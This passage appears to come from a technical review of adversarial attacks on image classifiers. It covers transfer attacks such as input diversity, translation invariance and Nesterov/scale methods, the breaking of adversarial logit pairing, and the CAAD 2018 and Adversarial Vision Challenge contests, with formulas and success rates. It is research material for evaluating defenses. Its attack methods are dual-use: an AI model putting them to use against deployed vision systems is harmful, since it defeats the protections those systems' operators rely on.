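Each T_ij is a small random change of perspective, as if the camera had moved slightly. The label ŷ is a classifier's prediction, because the contest did not give attackers the true labels. Huang also added random noise before computing gradients. The attack usually fooled undefended networks within three or four steps but took longer to fool adversarially trained ones, so he chose the step size and the set of networks separately for each step and dropped the networks it had already fooled.

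Huang's 62.8% success rate on ens3 was far above the 37.6% for momentum, but he used different source networks and test images.

Input diversity, or DI-FGSM, makes a single random change per step instead of averaging over several:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,T(x^{t};p),y)\big)\big\}$$

With probability p, T resizes and pads the image almost exactly as the random resizing defense does; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The five researchers who entered that defense in the contest also helped design the attack. They reasoned that if resizing stops most adversarial examples from working, the ones that still work should be less specific to one network. Raising p improved transfer but lowered success on the source networks.

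*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* tested four attacks on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet, using six other networks as sources and perturbations of up to 15/255. The basic iterative method fooled the model on 8.8% of the images. Adding momentum raised this to 15.8%, adding input diversity raised it to 30.4%, and adding both raised it to 39.4%.

The paper reports an average success rate of 73.0% on NIPS 2017 defenses, compared with 66.4% for momentum alone. The 73.0% average includes both transfer and white-box attacks, because three of the six targets were also source networks. The perturbation budget varied between 4/255 and 16/255, as in the contest.

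| Target | Also a source network | Momentum | Momentum and input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser (1st place) | No | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Random resizing (2nd place) | No | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas (3rd place) | No | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | Yes | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Inception-ResNet, ensemble training | Yes | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Inception v3, ordinary training | Yes | 98.7% | 97.9% |
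| Average | | 66.4% | 73.0% |

On the three contest defenses alone, the average rises from 35.7% to 51.4%, a much larger gain than in the headline figures. The gain is greatest against random resizing, which the attack imitates. Even these three are not pure transfer tests, because the first two defenses put their preprocessing in front of networks that the attacker used as sources.

### Translation invariance

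The denoiser still resisted well. Dong and colleagues compared maps of the image regions that different networks rely on. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, while the defended ones relied on others, so a perturbation fitted to one ordinary network's regions might miss what a defended network looks at. Their remedy was to make the perturbation work on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

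$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,L\big(\theta,T_{ij}(x^{adv}),y\big)$$

Here T_ij shifts the image by i pixels one way and j pixels the other. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, every step would need 225 gradients. Dong and colleagues assumed that the gradient barely changes when the image shifts by a few pixels. Each of the 225 terms is then the original gradient, moved by a few pixels, and their weighted sum is a blurred version of that gradient. TI-FGSM therefore computes one gradient and blurs it with a grid of weights W:

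$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Suppose five neighboring pixels have gradients of +3, −2, +4, −1 and +2. FGSM moves them alternately up and down. Averaging each of the middle three gradients with its two neighbors gives about +1.7, +0.3 and +1.7, so all three pixels move up. This makes the perturbation smoother and therefore harder for a denoiser or a median filter to remove. toshi-k had used similar smoothing in the 2017 contest.

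The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. If shifting an image left the loss exactly unchanged, the sum over shifted copies would equal the original loss, and blurring its gradient would have no justification. Dong and colleagues checked that the average loss stays nearly constant for shifts of up to ten pixels, but that doesn't show that the gradient stays in place. The method's effectiveness is a better argument for it than the derivation. Blurring also combines easily with momentum and input diversity, since it only changes the gradient they use.

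### Nesterov steps and scaled copies

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, took two more ideas from the comparison with training. The first changes where the attack computes its gradient. Nesterov's method, a variant of momentum from 1983, first jumps ahead along the running total and measures the gradient there:

$$x^{nes}=x^{t}+\alpha\,\mu\,g^{t},\qquad g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{nes},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{nes},y)\|_1}$$

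The rest of the update is the same as in MI-FGSM. If the slope is about to reverse, the attack can change direction one step earlier.

In the formula, dividing by the sum of 268,203 absolute values makes each entry of g tiny, so after 15 steps of 1.6 the jump would change pixel values by less than 0.0001 on average. Dividing by the mean of those absolute values would make the jump 268,203 times longer. Anyone comparing implementations of the attack therefore needs to check whether each one divides by the sum or the mean.

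The second idea averages gradients over darker copies of the image, in which every pixel value is divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}L\big(\theta,\,x^{adv}/2^{i},\,y\big),\qquad m=5$$

Lin and colleagues found that the average loss hardly changes when pixel values are multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 1.3. Each scaled copy of an image therefore acts like an extra source network that needs no training. The darkest copy, scaled by 1/16 (about 0.06), is outside that range.

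Most of the improvement on defended networks seems to come from the scaled copies. In attacks computed on a single Inception v3, the basic iterative method fooled ens3 on 3.6% of the images. Nesterov steps raised this to 12.9%, and adding the scaled copies raised it to 31.6%. The copies require five gradients per step instead of one, so this comparison favors the new attack.

### Success on the released networks

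The next table gives success rates against the three released ensemble-trained networks at 16/255. Every attack used four ordinary networks as sources: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet. The rows with ResNet-152 come from Dong and colleagues, who used 1,000 images from the 2017 contest. The rows with ResNet-101 come from Lin and colleagues, who used 1,000 ImageNet validation images.

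| Attack | ResNet source | ens3 | ens4 | Inception-ResNet (ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-152 | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| FGSM, translation | ResNet-152 | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Momentum | ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum, translation | ResNet-152 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Input diversity | ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity, translation | ResNet-152 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
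| Input diversity, translation | ResNet-101 | 85.2% | 80.2% | 73.3% |
| Input diversity, translation, Nesterov, scaling | ResNet-101 | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.3% |

These results overturn the 2016 argument that, because iterative attacks transfer poorly, adversarial training protects a network whose weights are secret. The poor transfer was specific to two plain iterative methods computed on one network at a time. The attacks in the lower rows are also iterative but transfer much better than FGSM. The attackers needed neither a defended network among their sources nor knowledge of the defense. The 78.0% in the table also matches the 22% accuracy that Tramèr's group acknowledged for its most robust network in the 2020 revision of its paper.

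The preprocessing defenses did no better. Lin and colleagues' strongest attack fooled the guided denoiser on 96.1% of the images and random resizing on 91.3%, compared with 36.9% and 29.3% for an attack using momentum alone. Randomized smoothing was the most resistant defense they tested, but the attack still fooled it on 71.4% of the images. This defense takes a vote over many copies of the image with random noise added, and has a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations.

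### Why targeted attacks still failed to transfer

At first, none of these techniques helped much with targeted attacks. The Tsinghua team used momentum to build an attack from six source networks, with a perturbation budget of 48/255, three times the usual one. The source networks assigned the target class to nearly all of the images. Held-out ordinary networks did so for 11% to 18% of them, and held-out networks trained with ensemble adversarial training did so for less than 1%.

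The region of the true class ends in largely the same place in different networks, but a direction that leads to the target class in one network may lead to a different wrong class in another.

More steps alone were not enough to make targeted attacks transfer well. *CAAD 2018* reports attacks with perturbations of up to 32/255 on NASNet, an ordinary network that was not used to build the attacks. Momentum reached the target class on only 0.5% of the images, even after 1,000 steps. With random resizing at every step, success rose to 42.5% after 100 steps and 71.5% after 1,000. After ten steps, the success rate was 0.9% with random resizing, 29.6% with a blurred gradient, and 45.9% with both. The researchers could not explain why blurring worked so well.

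Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, changed the source network instead of the update rule. They computed attacks on PGD-trained ResNet-50 networks, which had been trained with different limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Every attack combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance over 300 steps at 16/255, and directly raised the target class's logit. The table gives the share of images that each target network assigned to the target class. ViT and CLIP are transformers, unlike the ResNet source.

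| Training limit of the source | Inception v3 | NASNet | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.6% | 60.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 81.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 58.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks built on a slightly robust source network transferred better to every target, while those built on a more robust one transferred less well to Inception v3 and NASNet. Springer and colleagues suggest that slight robustness makes a network rely more on patterns that many networks share, but that too much makes it ignore fragile patterns that ordinary networks still use, so attacks built on it don't alter those patterns.

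Attacks from ordinary source models did not transfer to a target trained with PGD at a perturbation limit of 3, but the success rate rose substantially as the source model became more robust. This fits the earlier finding by Kannan's group that a source model with multi-step adversarial training produced unusually effective transfer attacks.

The choice of loss also affected transfer. Attacks built on the ordinary source model made Inception v3 predict the target class on only 10.6% of the images when they used the usual classification loss, compared with 43.6% when they raised the target class's logit. Early targeted attacks therefore failed to transfer partly because of their objective and short running time, as well as differences between networks.

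### Comparing transfer attacks fairly

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack on the same target. Three papers measured how often momentum with several source networks fools ens3:

| Year | Source networks | ε | Steps | Test images | Success on ens3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Six, two of them ensemble-trained | 16 | 20 | 1,000 from ImageNet | 37.6% |
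| 2018 | The same six | 15 | About 19 | 5,000 from ImageNet | 22.8% |
| 2019 | Four, all ordinary | 16 | 10 | 1,000 from the contest | 50.5% |

The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, a larger difference than the improvement reported for many new methods. The first two tests used the same source networks and nearly the same budget, so details such as the images and the step size may have had a large effect on the rates.

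Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers. Momentum beat the basic iterative method on every held-out network in the 2017 and 2018 tests, and blurring the gradient improved every attack that Dong and colleagues combined it with. Neither momentum nor input diversity was consistently better than the other. In attacks built on a single Inception v3, momentum fooled ens3 more often (8.9% against 5.5%), but with six source networks input diversity did better (36.3% against 22.8%). Adding momentum to input diversity also helped less as the number of steps grew.

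Several groups have built common test beds for this reason. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) puts more than 30 methods into one framework and looks for useful combinations of image changes and optimizers, and for sensible choices of source and target networks. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did the same for ten leading methods in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and still found no standard framework. They warn that existing assessments may be biased, list common practices that make comparisons unfair, and propose their own benchmark.

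*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) makes a second criticism, that the usual tests assume knowledge a real attacker without access to the target model could not rely on. It also examines how much the training data and the number of classes matter. In the ImageNet experiments described here, nearly all the source and target networks learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs. Dong and colleagues also chose the size of their blur by measuring success against several of the defenses they later attacked, which required access to those defenses.

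High success on the released networks shows that ensemble adversarial training does not stop transfer attacks, but it is weaker evidence that an attack is strong in general. Those networks were trained on single-step examples from Inception and ResNet models, which are closely related to the attackers' source models. Uesato and colleagues point out that transfer depends heavily on how similar the source and target are. An attack that fools ens3 on 96% of images may have little effect on a network trained with PGD.

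Carlini and colleagues recommend including transfer attacks in any test of a defense because these attacks are especially good at exposing gradient masking. They advise using a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without its defense, and attacking several source models at once.

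## Adversarial logit pairing

By early 2018, PGD training had produced robust networks only for small images, and nobody knew whether it would work on ImageNet. In March, Kannan and colleagues trained ImageNet networks against PGD with an extra loss term they called adversarial logit pairing. They reported 27.9% accuracy under a targeted white-box attack with a budget of 16/255, at which earlier defenses had almost no accuracy. In July, a longer attack left a network they had released with 0.6% accuracy.

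### The pairing penalty

Adversarial training teaches a network to label both a photograph and its adversarial version correctly, but it treats them as unrelated images. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. Training then corrects the label, but nothing in the loss reflects that the altered image is almost identical to that particular photograph. Kannan and colleagues added this information by penalizing the difference between the logits for the two versions:

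$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+L(\theta,x_i^{adv},y_i)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(\ell(\theta,x_i),\,\ell(\theta,x_i^{adv})\big)$$

The first sum is the usual loss on m clean images and their m adversarial versions, which PGD computes during training. In the second sum, ℓ is the network's list of logits, D measures the distance between two lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

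An invented example with three classes shows what the penalty adds:

| Class | Logit for the clean image | Logit for the adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 8 | 8 |
| Lynx | 5 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 5 |

The network gives "cat" a probability of 95% for both the original and the perturbed image, so the classification loss is the same, about 0.05. But the perturbation makes the cat look less like a lynx and more like a truck to the network. If D is the sum of squared differences between the logits, the penalty is 25 + 25 = 50. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the penalty would make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and ignore patterns that a small perturbation can change.

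Virtual adversarial training, an earlier method for learning from unlabeled images, uses a similar penalty but compares probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only logit pairing penalizes such a shift. Logit pairing consistently did better in its developers' MNIST experiments.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" also proposed two methods that need no adversarial examples and, unlike PGD training, add almost no computation. Clean logit pairing adds random noise to the training images and penalizes differences between the logits of randomly paired images. Logit squeezing, also used with noise, penalizes large logits. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for PGD training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, clean logit pairing reached 39.1% at 12/255, compared with 44.4% for PGD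 training.

### The reported ImageNet results

Kannan and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on 53 workers with Nvidia P100 graphics cards. The table gives their accuracies for logit pairing, label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the true class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels.

| Network | Training | White-box, top-1 | White-box, top-5 | Transfer, top-1 |
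|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Logit pairing | 30.2% | 55.8% | 36.0% |
| ResNet-101 | Label smoothing | 1.6% | 10.0% | Not reported |
| ResNet-101 | Mixup | 0.1% | 1.5% | Not reported |

An Inception v3 trained with adversarial logit pairing had 72% accuracy on clean images, down from about 78% for an ordinary Inception v3. Under transfer attacks, it did about as well as the ensemble-trained network, whose accuracy the attack in "Adversarial Logit Pairing" had cut to 47.1%.

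They gave the previous best white-box accuracy as 1.5%. Engstrom and colleagues list that figure as the result of PGD training without pairing. The 2016 single-step network also had 1.5% accuracy under the iterative least-likely method at this budget, so the comparison may have been with that network instead. Either way, PGD training could do far better than 1.5%. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) later reported 49.7% under ten-step PGD for a ResNet-101 trained without pairing.

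Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof of robustness, that someone might develop a successful attack, and that the defense was not enough to secure a real system. Their white-box test used only ten steps of PGD, according to Xie and colleagues.

### A longer attack on a released network

Kannan and colleagues released code and trained networks in July 2018, and Engstrom's group tested one of the networks the same month. That network was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, according to the page for the group's code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*.

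The released test program ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100, and accuracy fell sharply. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With random target classes and a budget of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network did about as badly at this budget.

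Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, attacked the released 64-by-64 network with a method that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary toward the original photograph. With perturbations limited to about 0.4/255, about one-fortieth of the limit in the original claim, their untargeted attack cut accuracy to 42.5%, while PGD left it at 53.3%. A targeted version of PGD with a different optimizer reduced accuracy to 0.6% at about 10/255.

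### Three explanations for the failure

Engstrom and colleagues compared the training method with the min-max objective of Mądry's group, which trains only on the worst permitted version of each image. They wrote the logit pairing objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(\ell(\theta,x),\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta^{*})\big)\Big]$$

where δ* is the perturbation that PGD finds. The classification loss here covers only the clean image. The adversarial image appears only in the penalty, so training never directly teaches the network to label it correctly. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended batches that were half clean and half adversarial, but the released network that Engstrom's group attacked had been trained in this weaker way.

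Engstrom and colleagues' second criticism was that PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class during training. The min-max objective requires the change that most raises the loss for the true class, and an attack aimed at one wrong class may miss it. Kannan and colleagues had justified targeted examples by citing advice from Athalye's group. Engstrom and colleagues, who included Athalye, replied that the advice was about evaluating attacks, not about training a network or showing that it is secure.

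The third explanation concerns the loss surface. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Around some images, the logit pairing network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss was lower close to the original image. PGD therefore needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but it still found them.

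The training objective allows this outcome. PGD computes δ* from the network's gradients, so training can lower the penalty by causing PGD to find only mild changes, much as training lowered the single-step network's loss in 2016 by masking its gradients. Engstrom's group did not train any networks to test which of the three explanations mattered most.

### Tests of each logit pairing method

For *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (October 2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained networks with each of the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset with PGD, first with standard settings and then with more steps, larger steps and many random starts.

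| Dataset | Budget | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 10 steps of 2, one start | 400 steps of 4, 100 starts |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16/255 | 10 steps of 2, one start | 400 steps of 4, 100 starts |

The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used random target classes on Tiny ImageNet. The next table gives accuracy under the standard attack, then under the strongest one. "Half" and "fully" adversarial refer to the share of PGD examples in each training batch. The Tiny ImageNet networks in the table trained on examples aimed at the least likely class.

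| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Clean images, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
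| Half adversarial, adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Fully adversarial, adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no real robustness on any dataset. They made the loss surface so uneven that PGD usually stopped at a local maximum. On MNIST, PGD with more and larger steps cut the accuracy of clean logit pairing from 62.4% to 29.1%, and 10,000 random starts cut it to 4.1%. For some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. If one start in 1,000 works, 10,000 random starts have a more than 99.99% chance of finding an adversarial example.

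The gradient-free attack SPSA also failed to expose the problem, leaving clean logit pairing with 44.8% accuracy on MNIST and logit squeezing with 54.1%. Like PGD, SPSA follows the local slope, so it can get stuck on a local peak. A defense that resists both attacks from a single start may therefore still have adversarial examples nearby.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better. When half of each training batch was adversarial, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When the whole batch was adversarial, it lowered that accuracy on MNIST and barely changed it on the other two datasets, and it lowered accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet images by 4.2 points. The tests used 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether the gains were real or came from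 a loss surface that still hindered their strongest attack.

The same experiments partly support the explanations from Engstrom's group. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy with pairing was 0.8% when the classification loss included no adversarial images and 13.5% when half of each batch was adversarial. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, training on clean images with pairing worked at least as well as adversarial training, so leaving adversarial images out of that loss doesn't always ruin the defense.

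When half of each batch was adversarial, switching to untargeted examples in training raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under the strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 17.9% without pairing, and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. The network that reached 20.1%, the highest figure in these tests, had only 37.4% accuracy on clean images, compared with 54.7% for the one without pairing. With fully adversarial batches, the same switch lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5% under attack and from 41.2% to 19.6% on clean images.

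Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a second network from the July release, which Kannan's group had trained on full ImageNet and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet. It had 72.0% accuracy on clean images and 31.8% under the standard ten-step attack. With 400 steps, accuracy fell to 10.0%, and with 100 random starts it fell to 3.6%.

### The unreleased networks and the fate of the paper

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence with Engstrom's group, but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released and were still investigating. The July attack therefore did not directly test the Inception v3 model that produced the 27.9% figure.

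There is still little reason to trust that figure, because both released networks lost nearly all their accuracy under longer attacks, including one that had scored 31.8% in a ten-step test similar to the original test. The released networks' smaller images are a poor explanation for the failure, since a 64-by-64 image has about 1/22 as many values as an Inception v3 image and should be easier to defend.

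Xie and colleagues cited the paper as a NeurIPS 2018 paper, but it is not in the conference's list of papers and events, NeurIPS's *Downloads 2018* (2018). ML Anthology's *Kurakin, Alexey*, a page in a catalog of machine learning publications, lists no other conference or journal version. Kannan and colleagues do not seem to have published the results of their investigation or a corrected figure.

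## The two competitions of 2018

Two contests in 2018 again tested defenses against attacks that the defenses' designers had not chosen, and each corrected a weakness of the 2017 competition. In the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018), a defense got credit for an image only if it withstood every attack on that image. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, part of NeurIPS 2018, attackers could query the model they were attacking.

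### CAAD 2018 and the all-or-nothing score

CAAD 2018 kept the 2017 contest's three tracks and nearly all its rules. Attackers again prepared images for defenses they had never seen. The code of the 2017 entries was public, so teams could build on the best of them. The perturbation limit was fixed at 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range and twice the highest limit in 2017. Programs had one second per image instead of five, but ran on a faster graphics card.

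The defense track used an all-or-nothing score. With A as the set of attacks, N as the number of images and the bracket equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$\text{All-or-nothing}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A}\big[\,d(a(I_k))=y_k\,\big]$$

The worst-case score averages over the images and then takes the lowest result. Here the minimum comes first, separately for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a defense on three of ten images, but not on the same three:

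| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

The average and worst-case scores are both 70%, but the all-or-nothing score is 40%.

With many attacks, the gap can be much larger. If 48 attacks each fool a defense on 2% of the images, the defense's accuracy is 98% under every attack. Its all-or-nothing score is also 98% if the attacks all fool it on the same images, but about 38% if the errors are independent and 4% if they never overlap. Adding a weak attack cannot raise this score, whereas weak attacks raised the averages in 2017.

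### The defense results

More than 20 defenses faced 48 attacks on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. The winning entry, based on the method of Xie and colleagues, was a single network that combined PGD training with layers for denoising its internal features. It classified 50.6% of the images correctly under all 48 attacks. The runner-up scored 40.8%. Every other team scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%.

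Xie and colleagues also rescored the 2017 winner, the guided denoiser, on ImageNet validation images. Against the five best attacks of 2017, its all-or-nothing score was 0.04%, meaning it classified about 20 of the 50,000 images correctly under all five. Leaving out the two most damaging attacks, from Preferred Networks and toshi-k, raised the score to 13.4%. A ResNet-152 with PGD training scored 43.1% against all five.

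The denoiser had won in 2017 with an average of 95.3%, and the stricter scoring rule explains only part of the drop from that figure. The rescoring also allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, while the 2017 attacks were limited to 16/255, the level at which the team had trained its denoisers. The validation images were also harder than the contest's. The stricter rule alone would have removed more than 83 points, because an all-or-nothing score can never exceed the worst-case score, and the denoiser's worst-case score in 2017 was 11.8%.

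Accounts of CAAD 2018 include perturbation limits of both 16/255 and 32/255. The contest's attacks and the rescoring used 32/255. Xie and colleagues used 16/255 to train the networks in their paper and to test them with white-box attacks.

### The winning attacks in CAAD 2018

Yash Sharma, Tien-Dung Le and Moustafa Alzantot won both attack tracks and came third in the defense track. In their paper, *CAAD 2018*, they say they first submitted the momentum attack that had won in 2017. They had to cut it from ten steps to seven to meet the new time limit, and it placed only seventh in a development round.

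Sharma's team then adopted the approach of iwiwi, the 2017 team that had trained a network to produce altered images. Such a network is optimized in advance, so a short time limit hardly matters. They took one trained for perturbations of up to 16/255 and doubled its perturbations. The table shows the share of 1,000 development images that each defense or classifier misclassified.

| Target | Momentum attack on eight networks | Trained attack network |
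|---|---|---|
| NASNet (ordinary training) | 92.9% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet (ensemble training) | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Guided denoiser | 69.9% | 100% |
| Random resizing | 71.5% | 99.9% |

Classifiers mostly labeled the altered images "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the photograph showed, because the attack removed fine detail and added puzzle-like patterns.

For the targeted track, the team had no trained attack network and lacked the resources to train one. It combined momentum with blurred gradients and random resizing. In a ten-step test, this combination made the guided denoiser predict the target class on 62.0% of the images, compared with 0% for momentum alone. The final entry attacked all five adversarially trained networks that Google researchers had released, but left out the ordinary Inception v3 because the team expected few defenders to use it.

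The team's own defense kept only the two highest bits of each pixel value, which leaves the levels 0, 64, 128 and 192. The team reasoned that this would remove any perturbation of up to 32, but a perturbation of that size can push any value from 32 to 223 to a different level. For example, 60 becomes 0, but an attacker can raise it to 92, which becomes 64.

In the team's tests, this defense had 2.0% accuracy against its own trained attack network. Adding random noise raised accuracy to 23.8%. Replacing every "jigsaw puzzle" prediction with the second most likely class raised it to 42.0%, but the team could do this only because it knew the attack. Accuracy under the momentum attack was 44.2%. Against all 48 attacks in the contest, the defense scored below 10%, which was still enough for third place.

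### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

Organizers from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain and EPFL ran the Adversarial Vision Challenge from July to November 2018. Brendel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the defense track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, whose images are only 64 by 64 pixels, because full ImageNet would have required too much computation for many participants.

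For each photograph, an attack could send the defended model up to 1,000 images of its own design, and the model returned only the predicted class for each. Models had to be deterministic and treat every image separately, so a defense could not draw new random transformations for each query or recognize an attack from earlier queries.

There was no perturbation limit. Attackers tried to make the smallest change that would cause an error, measured by its Euclidean length. A defense's score was

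$$\text{Score}(d)=\operatorname*{median}_{k}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\;\|a(I_k,d)-I_k\|_2$$

Here A₅ is the set of the five best untargeted attacks, and a(I_k, d) is the image that attack a produced against defense d. If an attack failed, the organizers counted a plain gray image as its result. Higher scores were better for defenses. An attack's score was the median length over all images and the five best defenses, and lower was better.

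An invented example with five images and two attacks shows how the score works:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Median | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The defense scores 1.8, lower than it would score against either attack alone, because this score, like the all-or-nothing score, uses the most damaging attack on each image. CAAD measured the share of images still classified correctly under perturbations of a fixed size, while the Adversarial Vision Challenge measured the perturbation size needed to fool the defense on half the images.

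Testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images could have taken two billion queries, or 925 days on one graphics card. The organizers instead tested every attack against every model on ten images, dropped the worse half of the entries, and repeated this with more images. This reduced the maximum running time to 82 days.

### Attacks that see only the label

Query attacks are harder when a model returns a label without probabilities, because most small changes to an image then leave the label unchanged. Researchers call these attacks decision-based, and *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) describes them as the stricter kind of query attack.

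The best-known example is the Boundary Attack, which three of the contest's organizers had developed. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it toward the original photograph:

1. Choose a starting image that the model assigns to the target class, or to any wrong class in an untargeted attack.
2. Search along the straight line to the original photograph for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance.
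3. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and check that the label is still wrong.
4. Take a small step toward the original. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image, and otherwise try another sideways step.

The Boundary Attack never uses the model's gradients, so masking them does not stop it. But Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) note in *Guessing Smart* that it typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to match the best white-box attacks. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and counted a success when the altered image came within a set distance of the original. The Boundary Attack had succeeded on 3% of the images after 1,000 queries and 33% after 15,000.

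### How the winners used 1,000 queries

Three teams took most of the leading places:

| Place | Defense | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

JeromeR, the team of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, computed attack directions on 11 networks of its own and queried the target to find which worked best. It computed half of these directions with a method from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018).

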